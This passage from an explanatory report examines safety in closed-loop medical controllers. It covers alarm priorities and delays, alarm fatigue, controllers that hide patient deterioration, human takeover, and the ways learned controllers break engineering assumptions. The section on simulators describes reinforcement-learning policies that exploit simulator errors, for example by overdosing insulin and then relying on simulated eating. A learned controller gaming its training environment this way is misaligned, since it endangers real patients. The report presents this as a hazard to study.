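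Hospital staff may assume that a patient's insulin delivery is automated when it isn't. The UK guideline notes that a patient wearing both a glucose sensor and a pump doesn't necessarily have a closed loop, because the two devices may work separately. If a nurse wrongly assumes that the system is adjusting the insulin, a patient who is too ill to manage the pump could be left with nobody adjusting the dose. A display that shows what the pump will do next, such as "Fixed rate: will not respond to glucose", would prevent more of these errors than one that shows only the name of a mode.

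## When does the system call for help, and how well do people respond?

A device that needs a person to step in has to raise an alarm, because someone who is asleep or in another room won't see even a clear display. The alarm has to reach someone who will take it seriously, even if they have already answered several false ones that day.

### Priorities, delays and escalation

FDA recommends that manufacturers of closed-loop devices follow IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for medical alarms, or an equivalent method. Under the standard, an alarm's priority depends on how much harm the patient could suffer if nobody responds, and how soon.

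| Harm if nobody responds | Usually too soon for a person to correct | Soon, but usually with time to act | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

A high-priority alarm flashes red and sounds a burst of ten pulses, and a medium-priority alarm flashes yellow and sounds three pulses. A low-priority alarm has a steady light and may be silent. FDA notes that any alert meant to control a risk counts as an alarm under the standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by calling it a notification.

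The same fault can need a different alarm priority depending on the treatment. If the sensor signal is lost, an insulin pump that can fall back on a sensible background rate may need only a medium-priority alarm, but a norepinephrine controller needs a high-priority one. A better fallback can justify a less urgent alarm because it gives people longer to respond.

The standard defines two delays. The alarm condition delay runs from the triggering event until the device decides that an alarm condition exists. The signal generation delay runs from that decision until the light or sound starts. Designers often lengthen the alarm condition delay to filter out brief errors.

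The delays before an alarm sounds add up. With a glucose alarm set at 70 mg/dL, the sensor may lag by 10 minutes, the next reading may be 5 minutes away, and a confirming reading takes another 5. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, it will have reached 50 when the alarm sounds after all three delays. A threshold of 90 would make up for the delay, but the alarm would also sound for people whose glucose was about to level off at 80.

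Forecasting low blood sugar can allow an earlier response without raising the glucose threshold for everyone. *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms*, a systematic review, describes an early system that ran five forecasting methods at once and suspended insulin when enough of them predicted a low. The system prevented 60% of night-time lows when three methods had to agree and 84% when only two did. The two-method rule also suspends insulin more often when no low is coming, so the designers had to balance missed lows against false alarms.

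Escalation means making an alarm more urgent when the condition persists or nobody answers. It matters most at night. The same review reports that 71% of 40 patients who wore an early glucose monitor overnight didn't react to its alerts. The original study may have counted alarms instead of patients, which would be less worrying, since someone can sleep through one alarm and wake to the next. If each alarm wakes a sleeper 29% of the time, and the chances are independent, then four alarms wake them

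1 − 0.71⁴ = 75% of the time.

The chances of missing each alarm aren't independent. A heavy sleeper, or someone already confused by low glucose, may miss all four alarms. After two or three unanswered alarms, alerting a parent or partner makes more sense than repeating the same sound.

*Severe Hypoglycemia*, a review covering children and adolescents, describes insulin pumps that sound an alarm at a low glucose reading and, if the user doesn't respond, suspend background insulin for up to two hours. Delivery then resumes at the programmed rate. A norepinephrine pump has no equally safe fallback, so its alarm has to reach a clinician.

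### Alarms about the patient, the equipment and the controller

IEC 60601-1-8 divides alarm conditions into physiological ones, which concern the patient, and technical ones, which concern the equipment. A closed-loop system also needs alarms for when the controller is nearing its limits.

| Subject of the alarm | Example | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Glucose is below 70 mg/dL | Eat sugar |
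| Equipment | The sensor has failed or the tubing is blocked | Replace the part and be ready to treat by hand |
| Controller's limits | The pump is at its maximum rate and blood pressure is still below target | Find the cause and decide whether to take over |

The last of these, failure to reach the target, is the hardest to interpret. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* points out that a controller may miss its pressure goal because of the patient's illness or a technical failure. If a pump has run at its maximum rate for ten minutes without effect, the patient may be bleeding, or the drug may be dripping onto the floor. An alarm that reads only "Target not reached" doesn't help the clinician tell which. A more useful alarm would describe the state of the pump and the patient and suggest what to check, for example "Maximum rate for 10 minutes, pressure 58 and falling, pump reports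 normal flow, check the line and the patient."

The right waiting time for this alarm depends on how fast the treatment works. A norepinephrine controller that has been at its maximum for eight minutes with no response is probably failing, but eight minutes is almost no evidence of failure with insulin, which acts more slowly. An insulin alarm has to either wait an hour or more or compare glucose with a forecast of where it should be by now.

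Silence can also be ambiguous, because it might mean that everything is fine or that the alarm system has failed. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* recommends that the device also show when every part is working as planned, an idea borrowed from spaceflight. It also recommends specific alerts for unexpected pressures or drug doses. Felippe and colleagues want the clinician, as well as the algorithm, to see signal quality. An anaesthetist who sees the signal getting worse can fix a loose cable before the loop has to stop. A learned controller could also display an estimate of its own uncertainty, if that estimate is reliable.

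### How a good controller hides deterioration

Take again the patient whose norepinephrine infusion tripled while their blood pressure stayed at 70 mmHg. Suppose that each mL/h of the drug raises pressure by 2 mmHg, so that

measured pressure = pressure without the drug + 2 × infusion rate

At first, the patient's pressure would be 60 mmHg without the drug, and an infusion of 5 mL/h raises it to 70. Then the patient starts to bleed, and the pressure they would have without the drug falls by 0.5 mmHg a minute. The monitor's low-pressure alarm is set at 60, and the controller's maximum rate is 20 mL/h.

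| Minutes since bleeding began | Pressure without the drug | Measured pressure with a fixed 5 mL/h | Infusion set by the controller | Measured pressure with the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 70 |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 15 | 70 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

With a fixed infusion, the pressure alarm sounds after 20 minutes, and staff can look for the bleeding. With the controller, it sounds after 80 minutes. By then the drug is at its maximum, the patient has been bleeding for an hour longer, and any further bleeding lowers the pressure directly. The controller has done exactly what its designers asked, and it has also disabled the alarm that would have revealed the problem. (The numbers are invented, and a real patient's response to the drug would change as they lost blood.)

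A nurse who has to turn up an infusion by hand three times in half an hour will usually wonder why. FDA also notes that, without automation, a clinician might recognise a patient's deterioration from the need to change the dose. When a device adjusts the dose automatically, the clinician loses this warning sign, so the device has to replace it with an alarm based on the dose.

Designers can work out a starting value for the dose alarm from the pressure alarm that the controller has suppressed. In the example, the monitor would have allowed a fall of 10 mmHg before sounding:

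equivalent rise in dose = 10 mmHg ÷ 2 mmHg per mL/h = 5 mL/h

An alarm for a rise of 5 mL/h would sound when the infusion reached 10 mL/h, after 20 minutes, which restores the original warning time. But patients respond differently to the drug, so a threshold based on an average patient will be too sensitive for some and too lax for others.

Dose alarms also need to compare doses over a suitable period. An alarm for a rise of 5 mL/h within 30 minutes would catch this bleed, because the dose rises by 7.5 mL/h in that time. But if the patient bled less than half as fast and the dose rose by only 3 mL/h every half hour, the alarm would never sound, even after the dose had tripled. Comparing the dose with its value at the start of the operation, as well as with its value 30 minutes ago, would catch the slower bleed too. It would also cause more false alarms, since deeper anaesthesia or a change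 of position can raise the dose.

The same problem affects other treatments. A ventilator can keep blood oxygen at 95% while the oxygen it supplies climbs from 30% to 80%, and an insulin pump can hold glucose steady early in an infection by giving far more insulin than usual. A record of past doses can also reveal oscillation, in which a controller repeatedly gives too much and then too little, even though the average dose may look normal.

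### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms from an apparently accurate system can be false if the event it looks for is rare. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. Suppose the alarm software wrongly flags 1% of them:

false alarms = 288 × 0.01 = 2.9 a day

Now suppose the user has one real low every two days, and the software catches 90% of them:

true alarms = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 a day

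The share of alarms that are true is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 2.88) = 14%, or about one in seven. Changing the assumptions shows which improvements help:

| Change | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 2.88 | 14% |
| The software catches every low | 0.50 | 2.88 | 15% |
| It wrongly flags 0.5% of readings | 0.45 | 1.44 | 24% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of readings | 0.45 | 0.29 | 61% |
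| The user has one low every ten days | 0.09 | 2.88 | 3% |

Cutting false positives changes the share far more than catching every low, which barely affects it. The last row is the most difficult for designers of closed loops, because a better controller prevents more lows. If the alarm software stays the same, a larger share of alarms will then be false, and users of a very good system could reasonably learn to ignore its alarms.

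This arithmetic counts each wrong reading as a separate alarm, which overstates the number of false alarms because sensor errors tend to come in runs. If someone lies on their sensor for half an hour, six readings in a row may be falsely low, but a well-designed device would sound one alarm. If all the false readings came in runs of six, there would be about 0.48 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms would be true.

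Researchers therefore usually count events. *Forecasting of Glucose Levels and Hypoglycemic Events*, which compares forecasting algorithms, counts a new low only when a reading falls below 70 mg/dL after six readings above that level. An alarm is true if it comes between 5 and 45 minutes before the low, and false if no low follows within 40 minutes. Under these rules, a warning 50 minutes ahead counts as a false alarm, although the user might have found it useful. Two studies with different counting rules can report quite different false-alarm rates for the same software.

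The Health Monitoring System, a separate alarm system intended as one of several layers of protection around the controller in experimental automated insulin delivery, had results close to the numbers in the example. *Design of the health monitoring system for the artificial pancreas* (2012) reports that it predicted lows 15 minutes ahead and, on recorded data from people's daily lives, detected 93.5% of low-glucose episodes with 2.9 false alarms a day. Even with this high detection rate, whether people would keep responding depends heavily on how often they really go low. About one alarm in seven would be true for users who had one low every two days, and about two in five for users who had two a day.

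The team also tested the system on simulated patients who received insulin for a 65 g meal that they never ate. Taking sugar when the system raised an alert cut their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL from 15% to 3%. That is a large reduction, but real patients may benefit less because they can sleep through alerts or have no sugar on hand.

In the first clinic test, a participant had taken about 3 units of insulin before she arrived, against the protocol. The controller reduced her insulin, and the system sent four alerts through the clinic's software and by text and multimedia message. She still had low blood sugar, but staff could manage it. The case shows why a closed loop needs alarms even when the controller behaves correctly, since only a person could give her sugar. However, this is only one case, and it happened in a clinic where people were waiting to help.

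### Can better predictions reduce the false alarms?

One way to keep false alerts rare is to ignore brief dips in glucose. In *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, Dave, Erraguntla and colleagues (2021) took this approach by training a model to predict sustained lows. This seems sensible, because people rarely need to wake up for a reading of 68 that recovers by itself. The risk is that the software detects a lasting low too late.

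Earlier warnings give people more time to act, but forecasts further ahead are less certain. *Hypoglycemia event prediction from CGM using ensemble learning* describes a learned model that could predict low glucose up to 40 minutes ahead, with an average warning of 17.5 minutes. Sugar takes roughly 10 to 15 minutes to raise glucose, so with an average warning, a user who responds at once can often prevent the low, but one who takes ten minutes to wake up and find juice probably can't.

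The Dexcom G6, a glucose sensor already on the market, warns users when it predicts that their glucose will fall to 55 mg/dL or less within 20 minutes. Puhr, Derdzinski and colleagues (2019), in *Real-World Hypoglycemia Avoidance*, examined data from 1,424 people before and after they switched to the G6 from an older model without this alert. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, a review of glucose alarms in young people, reports that a predictive alert reduced the time spent below 54 mg/dL, below 70 mg/dL and above 250 mg/dL.

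The evidence is encouraging but weaker than one would expect from the number of users. Everyone in Puhr and colleagues' analysis got a new sensor at the same time as the alert, so the sensor could account for some of the difference. The team also excluded people who had turned the alert off, who were the most likely to have found it annoying or unhelpful. All the researchers worked for Dexcom. A fairer test would give everyone the same sensor and randomise who receives the alert.

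### What happens when there are too many alarms

*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found about 820 alarms per patient per day in adult intensive care, and as many as 1,503. Other studies it cites found that over 80% of alarms needed no action. At 820 a day, an alarm sounds every 105 seconds on average. If a fifth of them need action, a nurse has to pick out one of those about every nine minutes for each patient.

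The usual result is alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised and respond late or not at all. Liu and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses and 5 nurse managers at a large hospital in Beijing to find out how it develops. Nurses described alarms with the wrong priority and sounds they couldn't tell apart. A manager with 36 years' experience said she sometimes didn't understand the less common alarms or know where to cancel them. Another manager said she sometimes paid alarms little attention because missing them seemed to cause harm only rarely. She also said the sound made her uneasy and her first reaction was to clear the alarm.

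Her last comment matters to designers because clearing an alarm is different from dealing with its cause. If a device records only how quickly someone pressed the button, silencing the alarm quickly will look like a good response. Twenty interviews at one hospital can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that simply making alarms louder would be a mistake.

People with diabetes can also turn the automation off. Users of the MiniMed 670G had to calibrate the sensor often and deal with the frequent exits from automatic mode described earlier. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) reports that one-third of users in one observational study stopped using automatic mode within a year. Their reasons included problems with the sensor, the number of alarms and the effort of avoiding exits. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*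 (Nefs, 2022) reports that up to one-third of users stopped within three to six months with a first-generation system. In some younger groups, average use of the automatic feature fell to 50% by six months.

Results were better in the trials that supported the 670G's approval. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) gives the median time in automatic mode as 80.6% for children, 75.8% for adolescents and 88.0% for adults. Trial participants volunteer, receive regular support and know that someone will look at their data, so they tend to persist with a device that others would give up on.

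Medtronic redesigned the algorithm partly to reduce the exits. Carlson and colleagues tested the new version for about 90 days in 157 people aged 14 to 75. Participants spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week on average (1.6 times for adolescents and 1.1 for adults). The trial had no control group. FLAIR, a randomised crossover trial, compared the new system with the 670G in 113 adolescents and young adults. According to Boughton and Hovorka, the new system produced fewer alerts and exits, and participants spent 86% of the time in automatic mode, compared with 75% on the 670G. Their time in range was also higher, at 67% compared with 63%, while time below range was 2.1% on both systems.

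Of the 1.2 exits a week, about 0.3 happened because the user turned automatic mode off. Another 0.5 happened because the pump had been waiting at a safe background rate for a calibration or a new sensor, and the time limit passed. So at least 40% of exits followed a task that the user hadn't done in time. About a quarter of exits happened between midnight and 6 a.m., when people are least able to deal with them, so exits were about as frequent per hour then as during the rest of the day.

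Getting back into automatic mode seems to have been slow. Participants spent 5.1% of the week, or 8.6 hours, outside it. At 1.2 exits per week, that averages about seven hours per exit, though a few long breaks could account for much of the total. Participants were likely to respond well, because the trial required a caregiver in the building at night and excluded anyone who couldn't feel when their glucose was low.

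A closed loop can also reduce alarms by keeping the patient in range. *Closed–loop oxygen control improves oxygenation in pediatric patients under high–flow nasal oxygen* (Sandal, Ceylan and colleagues, 2022) studied 23 children in intensive care in Turkey. Each child spent two hours with automatic oxygen control and two hours with staff adjusting the oxygen by hand, in random order.

| | Automatic control | Manual control |
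|---|---|---|
| Time in the best oxygen range (median) | 91.3% | 63.0% |
| Alarms per hour (median) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Manual adjustments per hour (median) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Oxygen in the supplied gas (median) | 33.3% | 42.6% |

The fall in alarms was statistically significant. A controller could also prevent low-oxygen alarms by supplying too much oxygen, but the last row shows that this didn't happen. The children received less oxygen, although that difference could be due to chance.

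The trial provides less evidence about what happens when a child is in danger. The children were stable, nobody expected them to need more breathing support in the next few hours, and two hours is a short time. If a child had been getting worse, the controller might have kept the alarm silent by raising the oxygen, and the lack of alarms would have counted as a success. Future trials should report both the number of alarms and how quickly staff notice deterioration. Hamilton Medical, which makes the device, employed some of the researchers.

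### Will the person rescue the system?

Many safety arguments for closed loops depend on a person noticing the problem and taking over. FDA names four ways automation can make that person less reliable. Automation bias is the tendency to believe the machine without checking, as when a user feels shaky but trusts a glucose reading of 140. Complacency is checking less often because nothing has gone wrong for months. Loss of situational awareness means no longer knowing the state of the patient or the device, such as how much drug the pump is giving. Skill degradation means gradually losing the ability to make the decisions the machine now makes.

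These effects are plausible for insulin users, but the evidence is mostly people's accounts and opinions. *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems* (Farrington, Murphy and Hovorka, 2020) reports interviews with 36 clinicians in England. Several worried that users would forget how to manage without the system and then not know what to do when it failed. A dietitian who had worked on closed-loop trials said that participants became a bit more lax because they expected the system to correct their mistakes. However, six of the 36 clinicians knew very little about closed loops, and most of the others were predicting what would happen.

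Nefs's review of users' experiences also describes people who forget key tasks, lose practice at counting carbohydrates and eat less healthily because they rely on the algorithm. Some feel very anxious about having to manage their glucose alone again if the system breaks down. None of this shows how much skill people lose, but researchers could measure that directly with a simple test. Users would estimate the carbohydrate in ten meals and work out the insulin doses before starting on a closed loop, then do the same a year later. Researchers would compare their results with those of people still using ordinary pumps.

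Too little trust also causes problems. Nefs notes that users who distrust the system may enter food they haven't eaten to get extra insulin, and that many are reluctant to tell their doctors. A study of override quality should therefore count harmful interventions as well as failures to intervene.

Hospital staff have more training, but they are often busy when an alarm sounds. In *Influence of Mental Workload on the Performance of Anesthesiologists* (2016), Sato, Miyashita and colleagues had 22 anaesthetists treat a simulated patient while adding two-digit numbers every five seconds. In the scenario with an unexpected heart-rhythm problem, the nine certified specialists still got 74% of the sums right and carried out all four key actions. The 13 residents got 37% of the sums right and scored 2.7 out of 4 on the key actions. The study did not involve automation, but it suggests that experience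 leaves people with attention to spare in an emergency. Future specialists may have less of it if automation reduces the practice they get as residents.

The equipment makes a difference too. In *Qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the usability of transport ventilators*, 34 operators with anaesthesia training carried out set tasks on four ventilators. They failed 3.0% of the tasks on the best device and 10.9% on the worst. Familiarity doesn't explain the ranking, since only one operator had used the best device before, while 24 had used the second-best. Most failures happened because people couldn't work out how to begin, even with help. Someone taking over from a failed controller would have to use the same menus with less time and nobody to ask.

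In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) asked 20 anaesthesiology residents and faculty to treat a simulated patient who lost two litres of blood in 20 minutes. The doctors repeated the case a week later, but this time a closed-loop system secretly controlled the fluids and the simulator ignored the doctors' fluid orders. The closed-loop system started giving fluid significantly earlier than the doctors did. This is good evidence that automation can react faster than people, at least in a simulator, but it doesn't show how people react when automation fails and they have to take over.

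No published studies seem to measure how long clinicians or patients take to take over from a failing medical closed loop, or how well they then decide. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia*, which proposes using operating-theatre video to time the switches between modes, says that researchers on closed-loop anaesthesia have paid minimal attention to these switches. FDA recommends that when a device's instructions rely on the user to step in, the manufacturer provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. But without published takeover times, outsiders can't judge whether the assumed response times are realistic.

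Driving research shows how to measure people's responses when automation fails. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes a simulator experiment where the automation stopped steering without warning. The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing, and they tested drivers with and without an extra mental task. They repeated each condition enough times to see how much people varied, because an average reaction time is a poor guide to how the slowest drivers respond.

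A medical version could use an ordinary patient simulator. An anaesthetist would supervise a norepinephrine controller for an hour while doing other work, and then the blood pressure reading would freeze without an alarm. The researchers would vary how much time passed before the patient would come to harm, and record when the anaesthetist noticed, what they did first and whether they took the recent dose into account. A second group would adjust the drug by hand for an hour and then face the same frozen reading. The difference between the groups would show how much the automation slowed people down.

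The study would need to be fairly large. If 20 anaesthetists all took over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take about 60 successes with no failures. For insulin, manufacturers may not need a simulator, because pumps that log every alarm, mode change and button press already hold the response times of thousands of users, as well as records of users who slept through alarms.

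## Which assumptions about a controller fail when it is learned?

Engineers designed most of the alarms, fallbacks and handoffs described so far for controllers whose equations they could read. Those designs depend on assumptions about how a controller behaves and fails. At least eight of these assumptions are weaker or false when the controller is learned. Learning isn't always the cause, because some conventional controllers have the same weaknesses.

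| Assumption | How learning weakens it | Conventional controllers with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Failure shows up as a fault | The model can be wrong while every part works | Any controller with the wrong settings for the patient |
| Engineers can analyse stability in advance | The response differs from one situation to the next | Predictive controllers with complex patient models |
| Similar readings give similar doses | Sudden jumps can occur where nobody put them | On–off controllers |
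| The operating range is known | The range depends on what the training data covered | Controllers tuned on one patient |
| Good simulator results carry over | Training can exploit the simulator's errors | Controllers tuned in a simulator |
| Behaviour stays as validated | Retraining can change any dose | Controllers that adapt to the user |
| The operator can predict the controller | No simple rule explains a dose | Predictive controllers |
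| Overrides leave the controller unchanged | Overrides become training data | Controllers that adapt to past delivery |

### Failure shows up as a fault

A pump falls back to a preset rate when it detects a problem such as a missing sensor signal. This protects the patient only if the pump can detect dangerous failures. A learned model can give the wrong answer while running exactly as its engineers intended, so the pump may detect no problem and keep following the model.

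Suppose a network learned to forecast glucose from data on people who were mostly sitting down. A user goes for a long run, and the network forecasts a glucose of 130 mg/dL in half an hour, when the true value will be 65. Equipment checks would not stop the insulin dose based on this forecast, because the sensor, radio link and tubing are all working and the dose is well within the pump's limits.

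Accuracy scores can also look good when a model is useless. Dutta and colleagues found that networks trained to forecast glucose five minutes ahead simply learned to repeat the current reading. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, that gives an error of only 10 mg/dL after five minutes, but 60 after thirty. The team therefore trained its networks to forecast 30 minutes ahead, with a mean error of about 7 mg/dL, similar to the sensor's own error. Even a mean of 7 could hide some dangerous forecasts. If 95% of forecasts were off by 4 mg/dL and 5% by 64, the mean error would be

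(0.95 × 4) + (0.05 × 64) = 7 mg/dL

Some forecasts will also be wrong even when the network performs as designed. The same team trained networks to estimate a lower bound for future glucose. If the bound is meant to hold 95% of the time and the network makes a forecast every five minutes, the bound will fail about 14 times a day. So one bad forecast isn't evidence of a malfunction, and a monitor has to look for a pattern of them.

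A PID controller with gains set for a large adult would also overdose a small child without registering a fault. An engineer who investigated would find the wrong gain and correct it. In a neural network, the error may be spread over thousands of weights, none of which is wrong on its own.

### Engineers can analyse stability in advance

A controller is unstable if its corrections make the error grow. For a simple controller, engineers can work out when this will happen before anyone connects it to a patient. Suppose it removes a fraction *g* of the blood-pressure error at each step, and each correction acts at once:

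next error = (1 − *g*) × current error

With *g* = 1.2, an error of 10 mmHg becomes −2, then 0.4, and soon disappears. Now suppose each correction uses the reading from one step earlier:

next error = current error − *g* × previous error

If the error has been 10 mmHg for two steps, the same controller now produces errors of about −2, −14, −12, 5, 19, 13, −10 and −26, and the swings keep growing. The error in this loop provably dies away only if *g* is between 0 and 1.

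Delays in real systems vary a lot. Felippe and colleagues put the total delay, from a change in blood pressure to the drug's effect, at two to four minutes with an arm cuff and 10 to 30 seconds in PID systems with an arterial catheter. They warn that a controller validated with one delay may become unsafe with a slower monitor or pump. This applies to conventional controllers too, but their designers can calculate how much delay the controllers tolerate.

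A network has no single *g*. Many networks are made of units that output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs. As long as the same units stay on, the network behaves like one simple formula. When a unit switches on or off, the formula changes, and so does the network's response to an error. A network with 16 such units can have up to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 formulas. Dutta and colleagues use this on–off structure so that an optimiser can calculate exactly with small networks. They also note that a lack of guarantees has limited the use of neural networks where safety is critical.

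Even a complete analysis of the network leaves out the patient, who is also part of the control loop. A proof about any controller, learned or not, may not hold for a real patient if it relies on a mathematical model of one. Predictive controllers with dose limits and complicated patient models are also hard to analyse.

### Similar readings give similar doses

Under the simple blood-pressure rule described earlier, a change of one percentage point in pressure changes the infusion by 3 mL/h, until the pump reaches a limit. More generally, engineers want a controller to satisfy

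change in dose ≤ *L* × change in reading

with a small *L* (here, 3). The smaller *L* is, the less a noisy sensor can disturb the treatment.

An ordinary network also has an *L*, but training doesn't keep it small unless it is designed to. Designers can calculate an upper limit on *L* by taking the most that each layer can multiply a difference between two inputs, then multiplying those factors together. If each of four layers can enlarge a difference up to sixfold, *L* is at most 6⁴ = 1,296. This limit is correct but not very useful, because the true value could be 2 or 1,000.

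A sudden jump in dose does the most harm where nobody expects it. Suppose a network gives 0.1 units of insulin at a glucose reading of 148 mg/dL and 0.9 units at 150, because the training data contained few examples in between. Ordinary sensor noise would then determine which dose the user received. Sampling training data more densely where the dose changes quickly, as the Virginia team did for its imitating networks, should make such jumps less likely.

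Conventional controllers can also change their output abruptly. An early on–off system ran the vasopressor phenylephrine at 100 micrograms a minute when systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) was below the patient's baseline and stopped it when pressure was above. A difference of 1 mmHg near the baseline could therefore switch the drug fully on or off. But engineers had set that threshold, so they knew where to add a margin.

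### The same kind of failure without learning

DIVA and its successor ADIVA, the two rule-based systems for blood pressure during caesarean delivery, contain no learned model. Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues compared them in a randomised trial and analysed data from 94 women (*Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension*, 2023). Both systems used the same type of finger-cuff sensor.

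Before each dose, ADIVA fitted a line to the last ten seconds of pressure readings. If the line sloped down, ADIVA delivered the dose in 4.5 to 13.5 seconds, depending on its size. If it sloped up, delivery took 30 seconds. When pressure was nearly steady, a little noise could change the slope from up to down and make the smallest dose go in more than six times as fast.

| | DIVA | ADIVA |
|---|---|---|
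| Median absolute error, relative to baseline pressure | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Wobble (fluctuation around each woman's typical error) | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Readings within 20% of baseline | 84.9% | 74.2% |
| Readings below 80% of baseline | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Women with at least one reading below 80% | 83.3% | 78.3% |

The differences in error and wobble were statistically significant, but the difference in the last row was not. The team also reported very small p-values for the shares of readings, but these overstate the certainty, because thousands of readings from one woman aren't independent.

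Felippe and colleagues' explanation is that the trend logic amplified sensor noise. The trial can't confirm this because ADIVA differed from DIVA in two other ways. ADIVA gave larger doses when pressure fell below 80% of baseline, and it kept giving small doses until pressure reached 110% of baseline, whereas DIVA stopped at 100%. A drug that raises blood pressure would increase the error when pressure is already 8% too high, even with a perfect sensor. Tan and colleagues suggest that both the early doses and the rapid delivery contributed.

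Hand-written rules that looked sensible made control worse. A trial that changed only the trend rule would show whether that rule was the cause. When a learned controller performs badly, researchers need to compare it with a conventional one before they can blame the learning.

### The operating range is known

Designers of a conventional controller can usually state which patients and readings it is meant for. They can also work out what it will do slightly outside that range, because the equation stays the same. A network's behaviour is much harder to predict in situations that its training data didn't cover. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

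Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well learned diabetes policies cope with new patients. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm to the usual search for reward:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ limit

In this study, the cost came mostly from low and high glucose. Both expectations are for the patient in the training simulator, so a policy that meets the limit has met it on average for that patient.

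The team tested eight algorithms that enforce the limit in different ways. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO subtract a penalty for the cost from the reward and adjust the penalty's size during training. CPO changes the policy in small steps that should each keep it within the limit. PCPO and CUP first increase the reward, then move the policy back within the limit. CRPO alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost, and FOCOPS uses a simpler approximation to the constrained problem.

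The simulator covered type 1 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine combinations, every algorithm trained on a single virtual patient. The policy recommended insulin doses and carbohydrate portions, while background insulin stayed fixed. The team then tested the policy, without further training, for seven simulated days on nine other virtual patients. These patients differed in characteristics the policy couldn't observe, such as insulin sensitivity and absorption. The team repeated everything with three random starting points.

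The study also used a risk index that penalises both low and high blood glucose. Its formula gives readings of 70 and 180 mg/dL a score of about 8 each, and readings of 50 and 250 mg/dL about 22 each.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
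| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

The team's example of a safe result was more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both conditions on the training patient, but all seven missed both on the new patients, where their time in range fell by two to three hours a day. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, so its small gain isn't meaningful. In type 1 diabetes, the other seven all caused more low-glucose events than high-glucose ones, and low glucose is the more dangerous error.

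The drop is unlikely to be a quirk of one method, since it appeared in seven algorithms that work differently. Its size is less informative. Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient to represent a setting where patient data is scarce, but a manufacturer with a simulator could train on hundreds of virtual patients, which would probably shrink the gap. In other ways the test was easy. The virtual patients complied with the recommendations, apart from some built-in safety rules, and the policy received the time and size of the next scheduled meal. (A filter that steered policies away from doses it predicted to be harmful won back up to 14 points.)

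The results show that a controller that meets a safety limit in training may not meet it for the next patient. But the study didn't test a PID or model predictive controller, so the results don't show whether learned controllers perform worse on new patients than conventional ones do. A PID controller tuned on one child would probably also do worse on nine others.

### Good simulator results carry over

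Designers of conventional insulin controllers rely on simulators too. The FDA accepts one widely used model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials for testing control algorithms, according to Dutta and colleagues. But a controller with only three hand-tuned gains can't fit the simulator's mistakes very closely.

Reinforcement learning searches much further. Each policy in the study by Kwon and colleagues trained for 5 million five-minute steps, or about 47 years of simulated treatment. The algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. For example, a policy trained on simulated patients who eat whenever it recommends food could learn to give large doses of insulin and correct the resulting low blood sugar with carbohydrate. That would be dangerous for a real user who was asleep and didn't eat.

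The reward can add further error. Kwon and colleagues scored each recommendation partly with a simplified forecast of the next two hours, which is too short a period to capture a dose's full effect. They found that policies with higher rewards also kept glucose in range for longer, which is some reassurance that the simplification worked.

A simulated patient can also share the controller's blind spots. Dutta and colleagues ran their neural-network controller in 2,580 simulations and report that glucose was in range about 73.2% of the time, with low glucose in only 2%. In some of these simulations, one network made the forecasts and another simulated the patient, and both had learned from the same recorded nights. If those nights contained no fevers, neither network had learned how a fever affects glucose, and the test couldn't reveal that gap.

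Good simulator results sometimes carry over to the real system, as they did for the tokamak policy, but its engineers had a good physical model of the plasma.

### Behaviour stays as validated

An engineer who changes one gain in a PID controller can work out which doses will change and by how much. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so the new version may behave differently from the old one in situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

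An improved average can hide this. Suppose an update increases time in range by 3 percentage points for 95% of users and reduces it by 20 points for the other 5%:

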